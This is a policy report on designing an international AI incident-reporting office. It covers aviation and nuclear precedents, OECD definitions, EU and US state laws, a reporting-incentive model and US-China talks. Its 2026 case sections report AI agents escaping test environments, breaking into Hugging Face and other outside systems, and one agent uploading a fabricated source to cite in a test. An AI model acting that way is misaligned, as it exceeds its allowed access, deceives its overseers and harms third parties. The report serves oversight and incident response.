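| System | Who reports, and when | Who sees the report | Protection for the reporter | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASRS | Individuals, within 10 days if they want immunity | NASA; others see it without names | Waiver of fines and licence suspensions | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
| IRS | National coordinators; urgent preliminary reports within a month | Approved users in participating countries | Restricted access | Event reports, studies, annual meetings |
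| WANO | Member operators, as a condition of membership | WANO, which sends lessons to members | Confidentiality | Recommendations, training material, peer reviews |
| Health Regulations | Governments, within 24 hours of assessing the event | WHO; other focal points or the public if WHO issues a notice | Confidential consultation | Advice, risk assessments, notices |

Immunity gives pilots a reason to report to ASRS, and NASA's independence from the regulator, the FAA, makes the promise of immunity believable. The FAA had already offered immunity before NASA took over, which suggests it did not consider the promise sufficient by itself. However, no one has tested the effects of immunity and independence separately, and the enthusiastic comments NASA received in 2025 came from people who chose to write in.

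ASRS also relies on airlines that already collect safety reports from their staff. These airlines forward 85% of the reports it expects to receive. If AI developers do not have good internal reporting, a secretariat will have little to collect.

The IRS relies on domestic laws that require operators to report events to their regulator. Someone has usually investigated an event by the time the national coordinator decides whether to share it abroad. The Convention on Nuclear Safety also requires its parties to share important operating experience, but countries don't always meet their treaty duties. Thirteen parties, including Angola, submitted no national report for the convention's 2026 review meeting.

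WANO uses peer pressure, which depends on a shared interest and on inspections. An accident at one plant could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere, so operators care how others run their plants. Inspections matter because a good safety score would mean much less if operators scored themselves.

The International Health Regulations impose the strongest formal duty to report but have failed most clearly. Governments must report their own outbreaks, sometimes before they are sure of the facts, and other countries may respond by closing their borders. Peer pressure is weaker here because no one inspects a country's hospitals for unreported outbreaks.

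### What could be copied for AI?

The feature of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that an AI scheme could copy most easily is the separation of reporting from enforcement. The scheme would need a host that engineers and companies trust and that has no power to punish them. The host would also need a rule for serious cases, as ASRS does not withhold reports of crimes or accidents from the authorities.

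The immunity is harder to copy because it depends on licensing. The FAA can waive a pilot's licence suspension, but AI engineers have no licences. They may worry more about losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, and an international secretariat cannot protect them from either. The American railway reporting system is a more useful model because it uses agreements between the regulator and individual companies, which can protect staff from discipline by their employer. A few willing AI developers could sign similar agreements without waiting for a new law, though regulators would also have to sign for the agreements to cover fines.

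Removing names would also protect AI reporters less than it protects pilots. One pilot's mistake is hard to trace among more than 100,000 reports a year. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report with enough technical detail to be useful may reveal which one it came from. AI reports would therefore need restricted access like that of the IRS, with a shorter, less revealing version for wider circulation.

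The IRS's basic arrangement suits rival states fairly well. Each country decides what to send, a small office checks and forwards it, and no country has to accept foreign inspectors. China, Russia and the United States all take part on those terms. An AI secretariat could also copy the IRS's observer status, for countries without frontier developers, and its right to ask about incidents it has heard of elsewhere. Asking takes almost no effort and makes it a little more awkward for a country not to report an incident.

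The IRS's deadlines would not suit AI. A report that takes three months is still useful to a plant that will run for decades, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model involved. Urgent warnings would be better based on the five-day screening at ASRS or the 24-hour notifications to WHO, with the full investigation to follow.

AI also has only part of the advantage that nuclear plants get from common equipment. The plants use similar pumps, valves and emergency diesel generators, so a fault in one can point to the same fault in another. AI developers keep the details of their models secret, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. Lessons about widely used software, open-weight models or the ways agents escape test environments would transfer better.

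WANO's inspections and the Health Regulations' legal duties would be the hardest features to reproduce for AI. Nuclear operators let competitors' experts into their plants because they have agreed on common standards and have less to lose than AI developers, whose methods are valuable secrets. A treaty would take years to negotiate and might still fail if a government hesitated, as happened in Wuhan. A voluntary AI scheme could start without inspections or legal duties, but some serious incidents would never be reported to it.

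## What would an international system for reporting AI incidents need?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or probed other organisations' computer systems. Some of those organisations heard about it only months later. Whether anyone had to tell the affected organisations or their governments depended largely on what counted as an incident, so a reporting system has to start with definitions.

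### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD has the nearest thing to an international vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Their other terms build on this one:

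- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident.
- A serious AI incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

Hazards include both near misses and risky conditions in which nothing has happened yet, such as a design flaw. A secretariat would do better to record the two separately, because a near miss usually leaves logs that engineers can study, while a suspected flaw may be only an opinion.

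The incident category is wide because harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. A break-in that left a company with a week of repairs would qualify even if no one was harmed. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, and the laws described below set different thresholds.

### The OECD's form and its news monitor

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned these definitions into a form. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, one of them a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

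Someone could answer all seven compulsory questions without naming the AI system, its developer, the country or the date, which are all optional. That makes sense for a form open to the public, since a person harmed by a company's chatbot may not know which model it runs on. But an office needs those details in every report to notice the same fault at two developers. The form also has no question about when the developer discovered the event or whether the affected organisation knows about it. Perset and colleagues expect other users to make more questions compulsory, so a secretariat could adapt the form.

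The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it worked in September 2025:

1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest.
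3. The models then classify the individual articles. If most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the database, and a model decides whether they describe the same event.

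The OECD processes about 1,000 AI-related events from news reports each day. It gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards it identifies from them, about 10 and about 30 a day. It does not independently check the reports, and it acknowledges that they probably cover only a subset of what happens.

This method is cheap and needs nobody's cooperation, but it cannot find an event that no journalist has heard of. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for an American reporting office, says that such databases probably capture a small fraction of incidents. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A company that reveals more about an old incident each month could therefore generate several entries for it.

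The number of entries also depends on what editors choose to cover. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share and others only occasional attention. A theme can get less coverage without becoming less dangerous. The OECD was developing a way for people to submit reports directly and planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Those additions would help more with recording harm to the public than with recording failures inside a developer's test environment.

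### What three laws require

Developers have the best evidence about those failures, and three laws require them to report some of it. The EU's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect at the start of 2027.

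| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | For the most powerful general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after loss of control or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Close to California's |
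| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | Close to California's |

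The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's threshold is the hardest to meet. The state defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, California officials said the case did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, whose authorities OpenAI did notify. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, regards the omission as a mistake.

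The European rules have gaps too. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places that episode below the AI Act's threshold for serious incidents. GovAI points out that even when a developer does report an incident, the EU does not require an independent investigation or make the developer share what it learned with others in the industry.

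On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not an agent that bombarded an outside website without obtaining anything confidential. GovAI's proposal is wider and would require reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

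### One event under all three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when all three laws will be in force, an agent at a Californian company leaves its test environment. The agent's model is already on sale in Europe, and the company has signed the Code of Practice. The agent enters the computers of an Irish firm that books hospital appointments and copies some files. The company's engineers discover the intrusion on 4 March and see at once that their agent was responsible.

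If no one is harmed and the company accepts that this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the European AI Office should receive a report by 9 March, since the Code allows five days for such breaches. California and New York will probably receive no report, because they would be entitled to one only if the agent had deceived the company's own monitoring in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

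If the intrusion also shuts down the booking system for a day and a patient is injured as a result, New York's 72 hours end on 7 March, the European deadline is still 9 March, and California's is 19 March unless there is an imminent danger to life. California, the company's home state, could therefore be the last of the three to find out.

These laws don't require the developer to warn the Irish firm in either version. Data protection law may require the firm to notify people whose files the agent copied, but the firm has to know about the copying first. Other developers learn nothing from the reports unless an authority or the company decides to tell them. If the booking firm were in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no right to see the reports.

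An international secretariat would get reports sooner if developers sent it a separate notice when they report to a regulator. This would also work when no regulator is entitled to a report. The secretariat could not rely on regulators to pass on the reports they receive. SB 53 lets California's officials share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but makes no provision for foreign or international bodies. European officials have their own confidentiality rules.

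### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in of 11–13 July, and made it public on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* dates the company's public admission to 21 July. During an internal test of hacking ability, the agents had used a previously unknown weakness in a server to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to be able to access. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller reports on 26 August.

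In two other cases, the affected organisations learned of the incident much later. In one, an OpenAI agent was active on the Australian government's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of that delay came before OpenAI noticed the activity.

An AI model targeted the statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) more than 16,000 times between April and June. UNCTAD disclosed this in late September, after OpenAI had notified it, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). The model obtained no confidential information and did not disrupt the service, but UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting. Public statistics sites get a lot of automated traffic, so UNCTAD's staff might never have recognised the visits as an AI agent's if OpenAI had not told them.

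OpenAI had also not disclosed the German wiki episode. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company told Reuters that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

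On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for its own incident disclosures, along with six new reports. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident can qualify without harming anyone, so the rules cover near misses. In the oldest of the six cases, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. The public learned of this 11 months later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

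Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists possible notification of third parties among the reasons for classing a case as complex. Cases with a victim outside the company may therefore take the longest to become public. OpenAI can warn the victim privately before publishing, but these targets do not require it to.

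### Where an international contact point would have helped

A contact point would have saved little time in the Hugging Face attack. The company detected the attack itself and announced it within days. On 16 July, an office could have asked every developer to search its logs for matching activity, but that would have produced the answer at most four days sooner. Developers could also have read the announcement and searched without being asked.

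An office might have helped more in the spring. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents took over the wiki that spring, and the activity at UNCTAD had started by then. If both companies had reported these events as they happened, an office comparing the reports would have seen agents from two developers acting on outside systems well before July. But the companies would have had to notice the events in time, and it is unclear how many they noticed.

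In the Medicare portal and UNCTAD cases, a contact point would have helped OpenAI with notification once it had discovered what its agents had done. OpenAI would have known whom to call in the Australian government and at the UN, and by when. But a contact point could not have helped OpenAI discover the incidents sooner. That depends on monitoring and on being able to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable tracing and the preservation of data that investigators would need.

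### The minimum system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices that any reporting system must make: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident count, whether an incident must have caused harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The cases above suggest answers for a small international office. Its main purpose would be to warn people who can still act, and it would accept voluntary reports from companies and governments, including reports of near misses.

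A developer in the first day of an incident won't have time for 29 questions. Croxton and colleagues advise requiring as little as possible while leaving room for more. An early notice could ask for just seven things:

- the model and version
- when the event began and when the developer discovered it
- whose systems it affected, and in which country
- whether it happened in training, testing, internal use or public use
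- whether it is still going on
- who already knows
- how far recipients may pass the information on

The OECD's form could follow within about two weeks, when the developer knows more about the causes.

The office also needs a rule for deciding what to pass on. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no working criteria for moving an AI incident from national to international handling. The OECD's scale is suitable for the permanent record, but it ranks events by harm and would put the activity at UNCTAD near the bottom. To judge urgency, the office could instead ask whether the event is still going on, whether it has affected a system in another country and whether other developers' systems could fail in the same way. Either of the first two would call for a direct notice within a day. If only the last applied,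 as with the file upload of October 2025, a warning to other developers within a week or two would be enough.

The contact list should include each participating government and developer, as well as large international organisations. A list of national offices would have missed UNCTAD, which is not part of any government. The office should send a test message every few months and follow up with anyone who doesn't answer.

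Not everyone on the list needs the same information:

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected organisation and its national contact point | What happened to its systems, how to stop it and whom to call | Within a day |
| Developers' safety teams and national evaluation institutes | The type of failure and how to check for it, normally without the company's name | After a basic check |
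| Other contact points | A short warning with recommended action | When their country may be affected |
| The public | Periodic summaries | After the developer has fixed the problem |

Croxton and colleagues suggest giving contributors fuller or earlier access to the data and withholding it from those who refuse to share even a redacted report. This is a sensible incentive for developers, but it would shut out countries that have no frontier developer and therefore nothing to report. Governments' access should depend only on whether they follow the rules.

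The office could control onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams already use. The sender marks a message red if only the named recipients may see it, amber if they may share it with people in their organisation who need it, green if they may share it with the wider professional community, and clear if anyone may see it. Waiting for the sender's permission to share more widely can delay a warning, so the rules should let the office tell an affected organisation the bare minimum if the sender doesn't answer a request within, say, 24 hours. The rules should also require recipients to say, before they receive a report, whether their country's freedom-of-information law could force them to release it.

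A report would then take this path:

1. The developer finds that its agent has acted on an outside system. It makes any report the law requires and sends the early notice to the secretariat.
2. A duty officer confirms by telephone that the notice is genuine and gives it a reference number.
3. The officer sends the affected organisation and its national contact point the details they need, or confirms that the developer has already done so.
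4. An analyst looks for earlier reports that resemble it and asks the developer about gaps.
5. If the weakness could exist elsewhere, the office sends a warning to the other developers and institutes.
6. The developer files the full form, and recipients report whether they found the same problem.
7. The office closes the case and includes it in its next public summary.

The early notice form should say that notifying the secretariat does not meet a company's legal duty to report to a regulator.

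### False alarms, duplicates and dangerous details

Even careful screening produces many false alarms when the events that matter are rare. Suppose an office received 1,000 reports a year and 20 of them deserved an international warning. If its analysts recognised 90% of those, they would issue 18 justified warnings. If they also misjudged 5% of the other 980, they would issue 49 unnecessary ones. Nearly three-quarters of all warnings would then be false, and recipients would soon stop reading them.

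Having a separate reviewer check each wide warning before it goes out would greatly reduce this number. If the reviewer rejected 80% of the false warnings and kept all the good ones, about ten false warnings would remain alongside the 18 good ones. The check takes time, so it should not delay the direct notice to an organisation whose systems an agent has entered. A mistaken notice would create an afternoon's work for that organisation. The office should also withdraw mistaken warnings openly and never penalise the sender, or people will wait until they are certain before sending one.

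Duplicate reports are hard to identify because the developer, the victim, a regulator and a newspaper may each describe different parts of the same event. For example, a victim may see strange logins and missing files, while the developer sees an agent working through a test. Software that compares the wording of summaries, as the OECD's monitor does, could easily miss the connection. Times, addresses and the names of affected systems are better evidence that two reports describe the same event.

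Merging similar events from two companies is a worse mistake than counting one event twice, because it hides the pattern the office exists to find. The office should link related reports and keep each one intact, then count events and reports separately in its public summaries.

Security-sensitive details need the most caution. The OECD's form has an optional question on how to reproduce an incident, and a truthful answer could give an attacker instructions. A central file of such answers would be a target for theft. The secretariat can avoid holding them by recording that the developer has the details and naming someone who can share them. If an agent has exploited a previously unknown weakness in ordinary software, as in the Hugging Face case, the software's maintainers need to hear about it first so that they can fix it before a wider warning goes out.

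### Countries with no one to call

A warning is of little use to a country that has nobody to act on it. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said on 20 November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). There are more than three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, but a high-income country still has on average more than 20 times as many teams.

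Better-prepared countries also have gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report from a Chinese-led group with foreign contributors, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Weaknesses were particularly clear in cross-border exchange and joint exercises. The assessment may have missed arrangements that governments keep secret, but those would be of little use to a foreign company trying to report an incident.

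A secretariat with a few staff can supply ready-made response plans and write warnings that a general computer technician could follow, though it cannot build response teams. Each warning would start with the action to take and name someone to call for help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for security companies, asked more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, while response plans came third for cost-effectiveness. Response plans are also easy to copy, so they would be a reasonable first product for a small office.

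Countries without a team could name a neighbour's team or a regional one as their standby. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what the standby team may see and whether it may touch the other country's systems, because nobody will have time to negotiate that during an incident.

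## Why would competing developers and rival states share information with it?

A warning system works only if people report problems to it. A developer that reports its own failure takes a risk mainly for other people's benefit, and a government that reports its own may be helping a rival.

### What a report can cost a developer

A developer's lawyers may be the first to object to sharing incident reports. Suppose a developer reports in March that one of its agents ignored a spending limit, and in June the same fault costs a customer $2 million. The customer's lawyers can use the March report to show that the developer knew about the problem. The report does less damage if the developer acted promptly to fix the fault, because it is then also evidence of care. Even without a report, the developer's own logs would provide much of the same evidence in court.

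A secretariat cannot promise developers immunity from lawsuits, because only lawmakers can grant it. If an international organisation hosted the secretariat, national courts generally could not make it hand over its files, because treaties such as the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities protect such organisations' archives. But a court could still order a developer to produce its own copy of a report.

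Companies also worry about their reputation, and some feel more exposed than others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese labs are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt them abroad, where they already struggle to win trust. But a company that says nothing may have to respond to someone else's account of an incident, even if it has an innocent explanation. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), which quotes Chan, gives an example. In October 2026, investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents, linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent, that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

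Trade secrets are harder to remove from an incident report than a company's name. To explain how an agent escaped a test environment, a developer might have to describe the test, the agent's tools and the monitoring that missed the escape. Competitors could use these details to work out how capable an unreleased model is. The developer can leave them out, but another company's engineers would often need them to check their own systems.

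Competition law limits what rival companies may tell one another. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information reveals little about prices or product plans. AI test results are legally riskier to share, because news that a model recently failed a safety test also suggests that its launch will be late. If several developers then agreed to hold back their models until they had fixed the fault, a competition authority might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if their reasons were good.

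Developers that share information through a neutral office still face antitrust risk, because authorities also pursue rivals that coordinate through an intermediary. To reduce that risk, the office could remove release dates, prices and customers' names from reports and refuse to recommend launch dates. It could also ask authorities for an opinion in advance. The US Justice Department, for example, will tell companies on request whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

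In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange technical signs of cyber threats. It would probably cover information about an attempt to steal a model, but probably not information about a model that deceived its own testers. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before renewing it for a short period, which gave companies little reason to build a permanent scheme on it.

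### What a developer gets back

Developers that share information benefit mainly from the warnings they get from other companies. If one developer's agents have reached the internet through a weakness in a common type of server, engineers at other companies can check their own servers for it in an afternoon. Without the warning, they might not find it until their own agents used it.

Developers also have some interest in preventing one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do in their peer-review system. A disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them. A company that expects outsiders to discover an incident may also prefer to give its own account first.

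Reporting an incident hurts a company immediately, while the benefit depends on what other companies report later. The company could also stay silent and still receive their warnings, as long as nobody noticed.

### A simple model of the choice

This illustrative game uses invented numbers. In each round, each of *n* developers has one incident, which it can report or conceal. Reporting harms the developer by *c* and benefits each of the others by *b*. If a developer conceals its incident, the others find out with probability *q* and exclude it from all later exchanges. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one.

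If everyone reports, each developer gains (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* in every round. The total value of this, with later rounds discounted, is:

((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

A developer that always conceals receives (*n* − 1)*b* and pays nothing, but only until the others catch it. Its chance of remaining in the group from one round to the next is 1 − *q*, so the total value of concealing is:

(*n* − 1)*b* / (1 − *d* + *dq*)

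Reporting is at least as good as concealing when:

*c* ≤ (*n* − 1)*b* × *dq* / (1 − *d* + *dq*)

With six developers, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, a developer will accept a reporting cost of up to 4.5 if the others always discover concealment. The limit falls to about 2.4 if they discover one case in ten, and to about 0.4 if they discover one in a hundred. If there were only one round, *d* would be zero and no developer would accept any reporting cost.

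A secretariat could influence every term a little:

| Term | What a secretariat could do | What it could not control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *c*, cost of a report | Use a short form, remove names, restrict access | Lawsuits and regulators' fines |
| *b*, benefit to each other developer | Compare reports and add a check that engineers can run | How alike the developers' systems are |
| *q*, chance of discovery | Collect victims' reports and ask developers about them | Whether victims notice an agent and can trace it |
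| *n*, number of developers | Admit smaller and foreign companies | Whether their governments let them join |
| *d*, weight on the future | Exchange information monthly, so that exclusion hurts sooner | Pressure to launch before a competitor |

Modest changes can be enough to make a developer report. Suppose a developer loses 3 by reporting an incident, and the others discover one concealed incident in ten. It will conceal the incident, because it reports only if the loss is no more than 2.4. It will start reporting if the office reduces the loss by about a fifth, or if the chance of discovery rises to one in six. Better detection makes the most difference when detection is poor, which is probably the situation in AI. Outsiders, not other developers, exposed the Tencent activity and some of OpenAI's cases.

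### Where the model fails

The condition shows that reporting can last once everyone does it, but not how it starts. If nobody reports, the first developer to do so loses *c* and gets nothing back, so non-reporting is also stable. A secretariat could help by getting several companies to begin on the same day.

Reporting some incidents also harms a developer more than reporting others, so it may report the minor ones and hide the worst. Suppose a developer normally loses 1 by reporting an incident. With the numbers above, membership is worth a net 4 in each round, and exclusion would mean losing 36 in future benefits. If the developer has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, hiding a single incident carries an expected loss of 3.6, so it will hide any incident when reporting it would mean losing more than that. A secretariat could receive a steady flow of reports about minor incidents and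 wrongly conclude that the scheme was working.

Developers also benefit unequally. One that is well ahead of the others meets new problems first, so its reports matter most, but it learns less from theirs and has the least reason to share. If it gains only 0.2 from each of the other five, it will accept a loss of about 0.5 from sharing, instead of 2.4.

If a safety office punishes a developer by cutting it off from warnings, that developer is more likely to repeat a known failure and harm people outside the dispute. The other members would also lose its reports, so they might quietly let it back in. Public warnings further weaken the threat of exclusion. If an excluded developer can still get half of the benefit from published material, the limit of 2.4 falls to 1.2. Some of that loss is worth accepting, because warning potential victims matters more than being able to punish members.

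The model also leaves out victims. If other developers can learn nothing from an incident, its *b* is zero, and mutual self-interest will not lead a developer to report it, even if a hospital or a government needs to know. Only a law, a customer's contract or the developer's own policy can get it reported.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest real example of this game. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time.

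The best-known use of the forum is against outsiders. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models by training on large numbers of the models' answers. The model above would predict this, because a developer that reports such an attempt admits no fault and so has little to lose, while the others can search their records for the same pattern. Even here, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared.

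There is much less public evidence of members telling the forum about their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members in the spring of 2026, when their agents were getting into other organisations' systems. They may have warned each other privately. But an agreement among developers does little to help an outsider such as the Australian government, which learned about the activity on its Medicare portal only in September.

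The forum also depends on its members' fees, so it is unlikely to threaten them with exclusion. If it expelled a company, the others would lose that company's fees as well as its reports. Still, the forum shows that direct competitors can agree on a legal framework and use it when they have a common opponent.

### Would an AI information sharing and analysis centre do better?

American banks, electricity companies and other industries have had information sharing and analysis centres since around 2000. A company reports an attack to the centre, whose staff can remove the company's name and warn the rest of the industry. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a similar centre to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the national cyber director.

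Gekker and colleagues want similar systems to link AI labs with other industries and government. Their panel ranked information sharing second in importance. They disclose that some of their recommendations, such as auditing and testing standards, could bring business to some of their employers. Their examples do not include information sharing, so there is less reason to discount the ranking.

An AI centre would have an advantage over the Frontier Model Forum if hospitals, banks and power companies belonged to it. These organisations may notice an intruding agent before its developer does. Their reports would raise *q*, because an analyst could compare them with developers' own reports. A government could also reward members with classified intelligence about people trying to steal their models, as Gekker and colleagues recommend, though an office with both American and Chinese members could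 hardly offer that.

Foreign developers, however, are unlikely to report their failures to a US security department. A national centre for critical infrastructure would also deal mainly with attacks, and might have no use for a report about a model that cheated on a test but harmed nobody. An international office would still have a role, but it could take reports from such centres instead of recruiting every hospital and bank itself.

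### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, where the two sides announced the channel.

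ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which match closely. Both provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another exchange of views in or by November, but the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term. The two governments could tolerate different names for the technology, but disagreement over what counts as an incident would matter more, and the passages on the channel do not define one.

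Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the US and Chinese systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), which cites Reuters.

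Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The most specific result announced was about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions and no autonomous AI in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. China's foreign ministry referred to preventing AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

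Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. These accounts give no opening date for the incident channel and do not name the offices that would run it. United Daily News reported that the next formal dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On the public evidence, the channel was still an agreement in principle in early December. The presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

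The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as one threat to the improvement in relations. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

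### Do the two governments know enough to use it?

A government can share only the information it has. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither government reliably gets the necessary information from its own companies, so both need domestic reforms before an AI safety channel between them can work well.

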